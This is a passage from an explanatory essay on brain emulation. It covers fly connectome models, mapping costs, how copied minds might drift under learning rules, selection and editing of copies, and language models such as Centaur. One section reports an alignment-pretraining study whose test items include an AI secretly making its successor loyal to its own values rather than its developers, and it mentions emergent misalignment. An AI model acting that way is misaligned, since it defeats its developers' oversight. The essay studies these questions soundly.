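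### What the reviewers wanted

The journal *eLife* published three reviews alongside the preprint. All the reviewers thought the warning was worthwhile, and one called Eon's talk of uploading deceptive, but they also found faults in the demonstration.

Two of the reviewers doubted that the sphinx was as meaningless as its makers claimed. A worm moves by bending rhythmically from side to side, and walking is rhythmic too, so the added network may have used a real biological rhythm in the worm's circuits to time the fly's steps. One of these reviewers suspected that it would be much harder to get a worm connectome to do something like steer a fly by sight. If so, the sphinx shows that walking is an easy test, but not that every behaviour is.

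Brunton and her colleagues knew that their model was nonsense because they had made it that way. The same reviewer asked whether they could have told from the finished model if it meant anything, had they used a fly's brain and connected the sensors properly. The preprint gives only the general advice to base each part on biological data and test the model's predictions in real animals. Another reviewer pointed out that modellers rarely know in advance which biological data to collect, or in how much detail.

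Testing a randomly wired network would help answer that question. *The digital sphinx* predicts that such a network could replace the worm connectome and walk equally well, but the team had not tried it, and a reviewer asked them to. Two neuroscientists outside the project made a similar point about Eon in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said that anyone who combines deep learning with a connectome should ask whether random connections would work as well. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network attached to Eon's body model in this way might produce a walking fly.

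To test this in Eon's fly, researchers would shuffle the connectome and leave the body, the controllers and the hand-chosen links unchanged. If the virtual fly still stopped for dust and ate when it reached sugar, the real wiring would not be responsible for those behaviours. If it kept walking but ignored the sugar, the wiring would be responsible for feeding but not for the gait. Shiu and colleagues ran this kind of test on the isolated brain in 2024, so Eon almost certainly knows of it, but the company's technical post reports no such test of the complete fly.

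Shiu conceded much of the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. By Zhang's definition, "digital twin" is not much better, since the fly whose brain was mapped is dead. Shiu also said that part of the company's aim was to show that the subject is no longer science fiction. The video probably did persuade people of that, but the behaviour it showed provides the least evidence about whether the brain is a good copy.

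### Adding the nerve cord

Eon needed trained controllers partly because its connectome stopped at the neck. The circuits that move a fly's legs and wings are mostly in the ventral nerve cord, which corresponds roughly to our spinal cord. Earlier maps of the brain and the cord came from different flies. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) presents a connectome of both from a single adult female. It covers about 160,000 neurons, and 155 people spent a total of 38.6 working years correcting the software's tracing.

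The researchers estimated how strongly each neuron influences every other. They calculated what would happen if one neuron received a steady signal and each downstream neuron added up its inputs, weighting each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's synapses. They then compared the influences on the neurons that drive muscles, glands and internal organs.

In most cases the strongest influence came from sensors in the same part of the body. The neurons that move the fly's throat, for instance, respond mainly to sensors in the throat, and the movement then stimulates those sensors. Almost every body part has a local loop like this. Weaker, longer connections link the loops. Sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, also influence the throat, perhaps to slow swallowing when the crop is filling too fast.

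The brain regions best known for learning and navigation have little direct influence on muscles, but they seem to regulate some of the loops. One likely circuit connects smells the fly has learned to associate with safety to a neuron that normally makes it back away from something unpleasant. A safe smell would excite the first part of the circuit, which would then suppress the retreat.

This makes a model of the brain alone look less complete than its neuron count suggests, and it strengthens the case that a copied brain would need a suitable body. If local loops control much of the fly's movement, Eon's hand-chosen links and trained controllers replace a large part of the system whose behaviour the model is supposed to reproduce. Some of the loops also involve the fly's internal state. One pathway appears to carry signals from oxygen sensors in the abdomen to brain cells that release insulin-like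 hormones, which regulate feeding, so an emulation without those organs would lack part of the system that controls when a fly eats.

These conclusions are provisional. The team had identified the cells on both sides of only 18% of the synapses it detected. Its measure of influence does not distinguish excitation from inhibition, and the researchers say it cannot replace experiments. Human brains may also not divide the work in the same way, although vertebrates do have local feedback loops in the spinal cord and brainstem.

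### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Storing images of a whole human brain at synaptic resolution would take at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 trillion gigabytes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

The estimated cost of mapping a brain has fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Schons now thinks it could take five years and cost $100 million. He gives three reasons. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can label neurons with proteins that give each cell its own colour. A tracing program from Google reduces the correction people must do by a factor of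 about 80.

Schons multiplies the cost of a first mouse connectome by a thousand and estimates that the first human one would cost about $100 billion, and each one after that tens of billions. A $1 billion human connectome would require the price to fall to about one cent per neuron. For rodents, correction alone has recently cost about $1,000 per neuron.

A connectome is only one part of an emulation. Schons guesses that a good model of a fly or a young zebrafish could be ready in three to eight years, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. This is less than his extrapolated price for the human connectome alone, so he presumably expects scanning to become much cheaper. He admits that the human emulation might cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave the same range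 for the small animals and "a few decades" for humans. This is not an independent estimate, because one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 survey. Forecasts in this field also have a poor record, including those made for the Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects.

MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, even though running a simple model of the human brain would take around 20,000 graphics processors. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce almost a million times as much data as today's largest optical recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain cell by cell in the foreseeable future.

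To get round this, they propose measuring both wiring and activity as fully as possible in worms, flies and fish, learning rules that predict activity from wiring, and then applying those rules to human connectomes. Success would depend on how much of a neuron's behaviour can be predicted from its structure. The evidence from the fly's feeding circuit is encouraging, but the evidence from the worm is not. Researchers may do better by also mapping the molecules in each cell.

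Many people expect human-level AI to come before brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Funding for it is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while companies spend hundreds of billions on AI. AI developers also don't need to copy the brain, so they can improve their systems without waiting for neuroscience.

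AI might speed up emulation, but probably not enough to close the gap. Software can take over the tracing, but Schons points out that technicians must still prepare real tissue, and much of that work can go no faster than the chemistry allows. If a team scanned a human brain and then found it had failed to record an important molecule, it could not rescan the brain, because the first scan would have destroyed it. A careful team would therefore practise on whole mouse brains first, and possibly on monkeys. Even with very capable AI to help, this could easily take more than a year. Chalmers advised building human-based AI first "if possible", but on present evidence it probably isn't possible.

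## Whether a copied person would stay the same

Suppose a team captured one woman's wiring accurately. The copy would start with her memories and habits, but it might not resemble her a year later. The model might lack some of the processes that changed her brain. The copy would also live in circumstances no human has lived in, and whoever ran it could edit it or keep only the versions they liked.

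### Why most models don't learn

In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a brain's state $x$ includes the strength of every synapse. Experience keeps changing those strengths, but most current models hold them fixed. These models therefore omit part of $f$, the rule by which the brain's state changes, and can't learn anything that lasts.

Finding out the rules of plasticity is a bigger obstacle than computing power. By one rough estimate, adding plasticity to a human emulation would double the memory it needs and multiply the calculations by 1.5 to 3. To find these rules, researchers would need to watch the same synapses for hours or days in an intact brain, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so each brain yields only one picture. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain. Zanichelli and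 colleagues add that recordings of a living brain are often not enough to determine a model's settings, so researchers also have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what happens.

Brains change on at least four timescales:

| Timescale | What changes | What a copy would lack without it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Each neuron's voltage and firing, in response to its inputs | Any activity at all |
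| Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Synapses that have just been active become briefly stronger or weaker | Quick adjustment to recent signals |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses become stronger or weaker for a long time | New memories and skills |
| Days to weeks | Neurons form new synapses and lose old ones | Lasting adaptation to a new life |

The equations for the fastest changes are well established. The slower changes depend on more of the cell's molecular machinery, and researchers understand them less well.

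### What slightly wrong learning rules would do

In a memo posted in 2026, a critic of emulation as an AI safety strategy argued that personality is especially sensitive to the slower rules that update the brain as it learns. Genes, drugs, hormones, sleep and stress affect learning through molecular processes that current models of plasticity leave out. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, which suggests that the brain's fast dynamics are fairly robust. The critic concluded that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably be coherent and recognizable, but would learn and handle its emotions differently and develop a different personality, much as a person might after years of taking a drug. It might also drift into states that no living brain can reach.

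A small error can matter because a brain applies the same rules over and over. Suppose a model gets each change to a synapse slightly wrong. If the errors are random and typically of size $\sigma$, they partly cancel, and after $n$ changes the total error is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If the rule always errs in the same direction by an amount $b$, the total is $nb$. After 10,000 changes, the total is about 100 times a typical single error if the errors are random, and 10,000 times a single error if they are biased. Real brains have processes that pull synapses back towards a normal range, and these would limit the drift if modellers included them.

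The critic's four supporting examples are not equally good. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, do stop people forming new memories, which is partly why doctors sometimes give them before unpleasant procedures. But these drugs strengthen the inhibition of one neuron by another, which happens within milliseconds, so they are at least as good evidence that errors in the fast dynamics would matter.

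SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, change how some patients respond emotionally, and some complain that their feelings are blunted. The drug's effect on personality is hard to separate from the effect of recovering from depression. Most people who take SSRIs for years remain recognizably themselves.

The weakest example is COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. A common genetic variant changes one of its amino acids, and the critic says this measurably affects cognitive style. Small early studies reported such effects, but pooled analyses have mostly found little or no difference on cognitive tests.

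Losing sleep clearly harms attention, mood and learning. The critic attributes the memory problems to processes involving protein synthesis, but the evidence for this comes largely from rodents. People also usually recover from a few bad nights, so the effects of those nights are a poor guide to permanent change.

So the examples support only the claim that brain chemistry affects mood and learning. None of them shows what a small error in an update rule would do to someone's character over several years. The contrast with brain injury is also doubtful. An injury removes some tissue and leaves the rest working normally, while a wrong equation would affect every neuron of the type it describes. And damage to the frontal lobes can change a person's character while leaving speech intact.

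To find the correct update rules, researchers would need many measurements of how a given type of neuron in a given state responds to a given input. The critic estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many a good model would require. Most of this might be a one-off expense, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in their update rules. An undetected mistake in the shared rules would then affect every emulation in much the same way.

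### A different body

People with severe paralysis provide the closest human evidence about living without a body. Someone who has been quadriplegic from birth can love other people, so love doesn't depend on being able to move. But that person still has hormones, hunger and a heartbeat, and an emulation might have none of them.

A copied brain would begin with its old attachments, whether or not they were useful to it. Some people object that a digital mind would have less need for love because it would not easily die and would not depend on anyone's care. But the reason a motive evolved is different from what keeps it going, which is why people who have decided never to have children still want sex.

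The same objectors point out that a person on a constant drip of cocaine would behave very differently despite having the same wiring. That is true, but the drug works by changing the brain's activity. Designers therefore have good reason to get the simulated body's chemistry right, but the example is only weak evidence that they couldn't.

### Running faster

In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict a society dominated by emulations, which he calls "ems". He expects a typical one to run about a thousand times faster than a human. He also expects the economy to double in a month, and said on The Jim Rutt Show that an emulation would experience roughly a century in that time. After that, he said, its mind would be too fragile to compete with younger workers. Hanson reasons that brains, like other complex systems, become inflexible as they adapt to a particular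 environment.

Old people often find it harder to learn new things, but some of that comes from ageing tissue, which an emulation need not have. Nobody has lived long enough to show what two hundred years of experience would do to a healthy brain. The evidence therefore supports Hanson's prediction that emulations would become less flexible with experience better than it supports his estimate of when they would retire.

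Speed would also affect whom the emulation spent time with. At a thousand times human speed, it would wait almost 17 hours for a human friend to finish a one-minute reply, so it would probably come to rely on other emulations. Its loyalties might then shift, as emigrants who lose touch with home often take on the habits of the people around them. Any fault in the update rules that builds up slowly would also appear sooner to people outside. A change of character that took the emulation a year would take less than nine hours for everyone else.

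The first emulations may be much slower than the thousandfold speed-up Hanson estimates. A detailed model has to update its neurons for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the processors must exchange results before the next step. According to a 2026 estimate, current hardware might reach five times human speed but probably not ten. Hanson assumes specialized hardware, so the two estimates don't strictly conflict, but a thousandfold speed-up would require far more than adding processors.

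### Being copied

Identical twins are the closest human precedent for copies. They share their genes and usually their upbringing, yet they become different people with somewhat similar temperaments. Copies would start with the same memories and the same brain, so they would probably stay more alike than twins for a long time. Hanson expects all the copies of one person, which he calls a clan, to trust each other more than twins do.

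We can learn little from twins about what it would be like to be a copy that someone plans to delete that evening. Hanson thinks such short-lived copies, or "spurs", would do most of the work. He expects them to see the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death.

A patient who takes a sedative before an operation, knowing that he will forget the next hour, is in a partly similar position. Few patients regard this as dying. But the patient wakes up afterwards, while the spur has to stop so that someone else with its memories can go on. A person might accept this arrangement cheerfully before being copied, then change his mind once he is the spur about to be stopped.

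### Having great power

The history of autocrats offers some evidence of how power changes people, but autocrats are unrepresentative. The rest of the evidence comes mostly from small experiments in which volunteers briefly control money or other people's tasks. The results are mixed, and even a clear result would be weak evidence about someone who could outthink a government.

Emulations might also be able to change their own feelings and motives directly. Koene (2011) argues in *Embracing competitive developments* that some minds will learn to modify their own reward mechanisms to get more reward over time, and that humans have already begun to do this. An emulation with access to its own settings could easily turn down its jealousy, for example. Many would probably be tempted, since people already use drugs and meditation to change how they feel. Those methods are slow, imprecise or temporary,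 so a person has time to regret a change and reverse it, but an emulation that turned down its guilt might no longer see any reason to restore it.

### Employers and selection

Even if none of this changed any individual, the emulations that people met could be very unlike ordinary humans. Hanson gives an economic argument for this:

1. Copying is cheap, so an employer needs to train only one good worker to fill a million jobs.
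2. By the time about a thousand people have been scanned to compete for jobs, wages have fallen to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation.
3. In such a competitive market, firms that use less productive workers fail. Most wages therefore go to the thousand most productive clans.

A thousand people is about one in eight million of the world population. In the interview Hanson put the number at only a few hundred. He expects the winners to be as elite as Olympic gold medallists and to work perhaps 12 hours a day. They would also tend to be married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and good at getting up early. Even if each were a perfect copy of somebody, the group would be very unrepresentative of humanity.

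The economist Bryan Caplan accepts that employers would select workers but expects a different result. In an Econlib post (2016), he asks why they wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In another, he complains that Hanson tacitly assumes emulations are just as human as his readers. Caplan's workers seem more likely if employers alone decide whom to copy, and Hanson's if jobs require initiative and teamwork. Some other commentators think employers would hardly need to select for obedience, because plenty of people would agree to be copied on very poor terms. An egoist, for example, might not care what happened to his copies.

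The economic argument depends on emulations being competitive. Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which now looks unlikely. The 2026 memo estimates that running one emulation would at first cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, the main customers for emulation might be people who wanted a particular person back, and they would have good reason to keep the copy accurate.

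### One worker and a thousand copies

Selection can also work within a clan. Imagine a company scans Ruth, a tax accountant of average obedience, and makes a thousand copies of her. Each copy spends a subjective month working for different clients. The company then keeps the copy that worked hardest and complained least, deletes the other 999, and makes a thousand copies of the one it kept.

After one month the copies differ only slightly. Say their scores vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.05, measured in units of the ordinary variation between people. The best of a thousand will on average score about 3.24 of these small standard deviations above the mean. Some of that is luck, such as having had pleasant clients. If half the variation in scores comes from lasting changes in character, so that $p=0.5$, the expected gain in each round is

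$$R = p \times 3.24 \times \sigma = 0.5 \times 3.24 \times 0.05 \approx 0.08$$

After 25 rounds, Ruth's obedience has risen by about two standard deviations, from the middle of the human range to above that of about 98% of people. This takes about 18 hours at Hanson's speed, or five months at five times human speed. The company has deleted almost 25,000 copies without editing any of them.

The numbers for $\sigma$ and $p$ are invented, and the gains would probably shrink as Ruth approached the limits of her temperament. But the final Ruth would remember 25 months of tax returns and no tampering, and she might honestly say that she had grown into the job. The company might also select for a trait it never considered. If the copies that stopped missing their daughter completed more returns, the surviving Ruth would miss her daughter less.

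The company could prevent this by restarting the original Ruth every morning. Her character would then stay the same, but she could never get to know a client or learn a new tax rule. Hanson suggests a compromise in which an emulation that becomes depressed or lovesick reverts to a version from before the trouble began.

Selection could also act on whole clans. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A spur that works for an hour and then lets itself be deleted would fit easily into such a group. In the abstract of a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), he compares these groups to social insects. He thinks they could help solve global coordination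 problems but might also override human values.

### Editing the copy

An employer who could edit Ruth directly would not need 25 rounds. The employer would want her to work faster, concentrate on the task and connect directly to other software, and would see little use for her homesickness or her taste in music. Some commentators conclude that if emulations are easy to modify, there will never be an economy of human-like emulations, because each round of improvements would replace more of the person with purpose-built parts, eventually turning the emulation into a tool.

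Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a similar process in a scenario called "The Mindless Outsourcers". Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Later, minds can be separated into modules and the most productive modules combined, and whole human minds can no longer compete. Bostrom thinks avoiding this outcome would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

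Hanson disagrees because he thinks brains are too complex to reorganize. He allows for about a thousand useful tweaks, and says that emulations might lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting but are unlikely to lose any major human capacity. He expects the features that support social life, and those shared with most other mammals, to last longest because so much else depends on them. His argument seems reasonable for the first emulations, whose makers might understand very little of what they had copied. It is less convincing over the long run, since a company that could run thousands of copies could test thousands of changes without understanding why any of them worked.

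Both kinds of change weaken the case for emulation as a safe route to AI. Supporters hoped a copy would inherit human values, so nobody would have to specify them. If the original turned out to be too ambitious or angry, the obvious remedy would be to edit the copy, but each edit would be another chance to get its values wrong.

Manipulating an emulation's mind might also be wrong. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company makes by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers. The company deceives her about whether she has escaped and erases her memory when she makes the wrong choice. It induces fear whenever she has an unacceptable thought, until she stops having such thoughts, and gives her an aversion to examining her own values. It also finds that she is most productive at office work when she believes she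 has just had a nap after a nice holiday.

Bradley and Saad argue that most people would call this treatment deeply wrong if someone did it to a human, and that Emma's mind is similar enough for the same judgement to apply. They list ten wrongs, including brainwashing, exploitation and the destruction of unwanted copies. The company could reply that it is acting in self-defence because Emma is dangerous. Bradley and Saad answer that she was no threat during much of her training, and that the company chose to create her knowing the risk she would pose.

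Another possible defence is that Emma likes her work and would agree to all of it if asked. Bradley and Saad reply that her agreement means little if the company produced it by deceiving and brainwashing her. Ruth's case is harder, because nobody edited her and her willingness came from her own experience. But the company chose which of her experiences to preserve, and none of the copies that objected survived.

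## Human-like behaviour in systems not built like brains

Ruth's copies would resemble a human being because a company had copied her brain. Language models already resemble people in some ways, but their developers trained them on human text rather than copying a brain. The models use a kind of network called a transformer, which lacks the looping connections found throughout the brain. If text can make such a network behave like a person, brain structure may not be what makes a mind human-like.

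### Centaur's predictions of human choices

Centaur is a language model that researchers trained to choose as people do in psychology experiments. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 experiments in ordinary language, together with the 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in them. The tasks included choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, remembering letters and picking the odd one out of three objects. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and left its 70 billion parameters unchanged. They added new parameters equal to 0.15% of that number and trained only these to predict the participants' choices.

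They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Before each choice, Centaur received the person's earlier choices and the results, and gave a probability to each option. If $p_t$ is the probability it gave to what the person actually chose on turn $t$, its score over $T$ choices is

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t$$

Lower scores are better, and $e^{-L}$ converts a score back into a typical probability. Centaur scored 0.44, or about 64%. The models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56, or about 57%, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, or about 56%, so training on ordinary text had already brought it close to the psychologists' models.

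Centaur kept its advantage when the team changed the experiments. In one of the training games, people flew spaceships to planets to look for treasure. When a new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than Llama or a specialized model did. It also beat Llama at predicting people's answers to logic questions, a subject the team had deliberately left out of the extra training.

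Centaur also shared at least one human weakness. People can learn to predict how other people will play simple economic games, but they are worse at predicting an artificial player whose moves have similar statistics. Centaur predicted the human moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who was not involved, told The New York Times (2025) that it was the first model to do all these types of task "just like a human subject".

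### Where Centaur differs from people

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole experiment. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after 50 turns. A model that always expects a player to repeat his last choice will be right on most turns, because players switch only occasionally. But if the model played by itself, it would stay with the first machine forever.

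Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When Namazova and colleagues fed Centaur's own choices back to it, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Plain Llama predicted choices less accurately but switched more convincingly. The comparison was with a simple learning model rather than real people, so this result alone doesn't show that Centaur departs from human behaviour.

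Two other tests did use human data. In the horizon task, players explore more when they have many turns left, since they can use what they learn in later turns. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur failed to reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored much as people do in this task and earned about as many points, averaging 54.1 to people's 52.8. The two teams measured different things, and a model could match people's average score without exploring less, as they do, when few turns are left. In the other test, participants sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning. Centaur, which had not been trained on this task, kept using old rules and stopped using correct ones much more often than people did.

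In other tests, Centaur performed too well to resemble a person. Jeffery Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. He could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond, according to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). These failures to reproduce human limits are some evidence that structure matters. Human memory is limited because of how the brain works, whereas a transformer can access everything in its input, even if it has learned from many examples of human forgetting.

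Centaur may also be predicting choices without relying much on the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which it did best. They removed the instructions in one condition, replaced them with an instruction to choose J every time in another, and removed everything except the list of keys people had pressed in a third. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two of the four with only the key presses.

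The result with the false instructions is the least worrying, because no participant had ever received that order and Centaur was meant to predict the participants, who were pressing other keys in the rest of the text. The result with key presses alone is more worrying, because it suggests that Centaur relies partly on patterns in the sequence, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, that have little to do with the game. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it was making some use of the rest.

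Other critics object that even perfect prediction wouldn't explain how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that the same method could model data from any kind of behaviour, human or otherwise, without proposing any mechanism of thought. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time using different mechanisms. Results from GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes cognitive theories as readable computer programs, support this objection. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), these programs predicted people's behaviour as well as Centaur or better. They can hardly work the same way as a 70-billion-parameter network, so accurate prediction doesn't establish how people think.

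Binz accepts that Centaur is not yet a theory of the mind, but hopes it will help people find one. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) later offered some support for this hope. AI agents developed theories from fifty experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and the researchers tested those theories on ten experiments with real people. They report that such theories can carry over to humans. These experiments all involved choosing between pairs of options, which is close to what Centaur learned from.

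Centaur is good evidence of resemblance in outward behaviour, the first of the five senses, but only within a limited range of tasks. It is much weaker evidence of the second, similar ways of thinking. It provides almost no evidence about motives or temperament, because its training data mostly concern learning and decision-making and leave out participants' personalities.

### A workspace inside a language model

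Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it reaches its answers as people do. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Claude, the language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They were looking for a counterpart to the brain's global workspace, as described by global workspace theory. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processes that mostly run in parallel outside our awareness, and a workspace that holds only a little information at a time. The information in the workspace is conscious because many of those processes can use it.

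A transformer represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the list $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final list at the same position or any later one, $t'$. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t'\ge t$$

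This let them find, for each word in the vocabulary, an internal pattern that generally makes the model more likely to output that word at some point. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space.

The team chose the patterns because the model could put them into words, then found that they had other properties of conscious thoughts in people. Instructions could bring a concept into the J-space while the model did something else. When the team asked Claude to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the count, but the J-space contained "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done". Only a few of the patterns were strongly active at once. Most importantly, when the team suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning, which shows that it was using the patterns to reason.

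The resemblance is more in function than in construction. Gurnee and colleagues say that a transformer has no clearly separate processors to compete for the workspace, and that information passes through it in one direction instead of circulating in loops. They are also unsure whether anything in the model corresponds to "ignition", the sudden burst of activity in the human brain when a person becomes conscious of something. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

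Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive findings about Claude, but it invited outside comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of the researchers. They helped develop the brain theory, so they were well placed to notice a poor comparison, though perhaps also inclined to find the comparison interesting.

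If the finding holds up, it challenges the view that a mind like ours requires a brain like ours. But it doesn't show that the workspace came from human text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a shared workspace is useful because a network can store an intermediate result once and use it for many purposes. If so, brains and language models might have developed similar arrangements because they face similar problems. Someone could test this by training a transformer on material with no human author, such as computer-generated multi-step puzzles, and looking for the same structure.

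### What models learn from text about AI

Language models learn from text about machines as well as people, and much of the text about machines describes them turning on their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words and parts of words).

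One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most writing about AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents included news reports, textbook chapters and passages of science fiction.

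The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to its developers or, secretly, to the AI's own values. The artificial documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The team kept the rest separate to see whether the effects would spread to them.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
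|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, which spread to situations the documents didn't cover. Bad examples had a small effect that didn't spread, and it disappeared after the team trained all four models further to be helpful and safe, as companies do before release. After that training, the model given bad examples made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. The benefit of good examples remained. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary one.

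These results support the claim that descriptions of AI influence how a model acts, but only for small models answering short questions. Choosing the right option in a short question is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real temptations. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences might be chance. Their further training was also simpler than what leading companies now use.

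Good examples also did not protect the models from "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general. In this respect, a model's character seems less stable than a person's. It would be odd if a week of writing faulty software made someone deceitful with his friends, though people do sometimes become worse after a bad experience at work.

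### Structure, data and drives

Training on human data can therefore make a machine behave in some human-like ways even if its structure wasn't modelled on a brain. So when a brain-like machine behaves like a person, an observer has to ask what besides its structure could explain the behaviour. The digital sphinx raised the same problem on a smaller scale, because training could make a fly's body walk whether or not the brain was a fly's. If an emulation team filled gaps in its model by training it on human speech or recorded choices, the model might seem human because of that training. The team would do better to leave out such data, at least until it had tested the model without it.

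To separate the effects of brain-like structure from those of human data, researchers could train a brain-like network and an ordinary one, each with and without human data. If only the brain-like networks behaved jealously or sociably, that would be evidence that structure was the cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because people too become recognizably human partly by growing up among others. A faithful brain model raised without company might turn out very strange, so its strangeness wouldn't show that the copy was bad.

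Supporters of emulation can also reply that conduct learned from text is shallower than conduct that comes from innate drives. A lonely person looks for company whether or not he has read about loneliness, and keeps looking even when he has to give something up to find it. A language model may only be continuing a familiar pattern. Centaur's trouble when it had to rely on its own choices fits this view, and so does how quickly text can change a model. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only in the last 1% of the initial training worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

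But learned conduct isn't always superficial. The good examples in that study still affected the model after millions of further training conversations. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and the improvement largely disappeared when they removed the corresponding patterns from the J-space. So at least some of what a model learns to say becomes part of how it decides what to do.

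A better test would compare a learned disposition with a built-in one outside the situations in which they look alike. Suppose one system has learned sociable behaviour from text, and another has a built-in social drive but no exposure to descriptions of loneliness. Researchers would first check that both were equally friendly in ordinary conversation. They would then leave each alone for a long time in unfamiliar surroundings, with only the results of its own actions to guide it, and reward it for work that left no time for company. If the drive worked like a human one, the second system should look for company more persistently the longer it was alone, and search less once it had found some. The first might do the same for a while, but if its sociability depended on familiar cues, the behaviour should fade as those cues disappeared.

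The text-trained system might still pass by imitation, since novels and diaries describe in detail how loneliness grows. To check, researchers would have to remove those descriptions from its training text and see whether the behaviour remained. Tice and colleagues had to replace about 9% of their documents to remove discussion of AI. Removing descriptions of loneliness would be harder, because people write about wanting company much more often than they write about machines.

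## What science fiction foretold about artificial minds

Writers were describing artificial minds long before anyone built a machine that could hold a conversation, which is why Tice and colleagues had stories about HAL 9000 to remove from their training text. Some writers imagined people building a mind from scratch, and others imagined people copying one. We can now compare the first kind of story with real machines. Nobody has copied a mind yet, so stories about copies mostly show what their writers expected, including whether the copy would keep the original's temperament and wishes.

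### Built minds

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country where the authorities are alarmed to find that he carries a watch. About four hundred years earlier, a professor had persuaded the inhabitants that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would one day be conscious, so they destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The professor thought people would keep improving machines, because anyone who used worse ones than his neighbours would be ruined, and that people would end up as something like well-kept livestock without the machines revolting.

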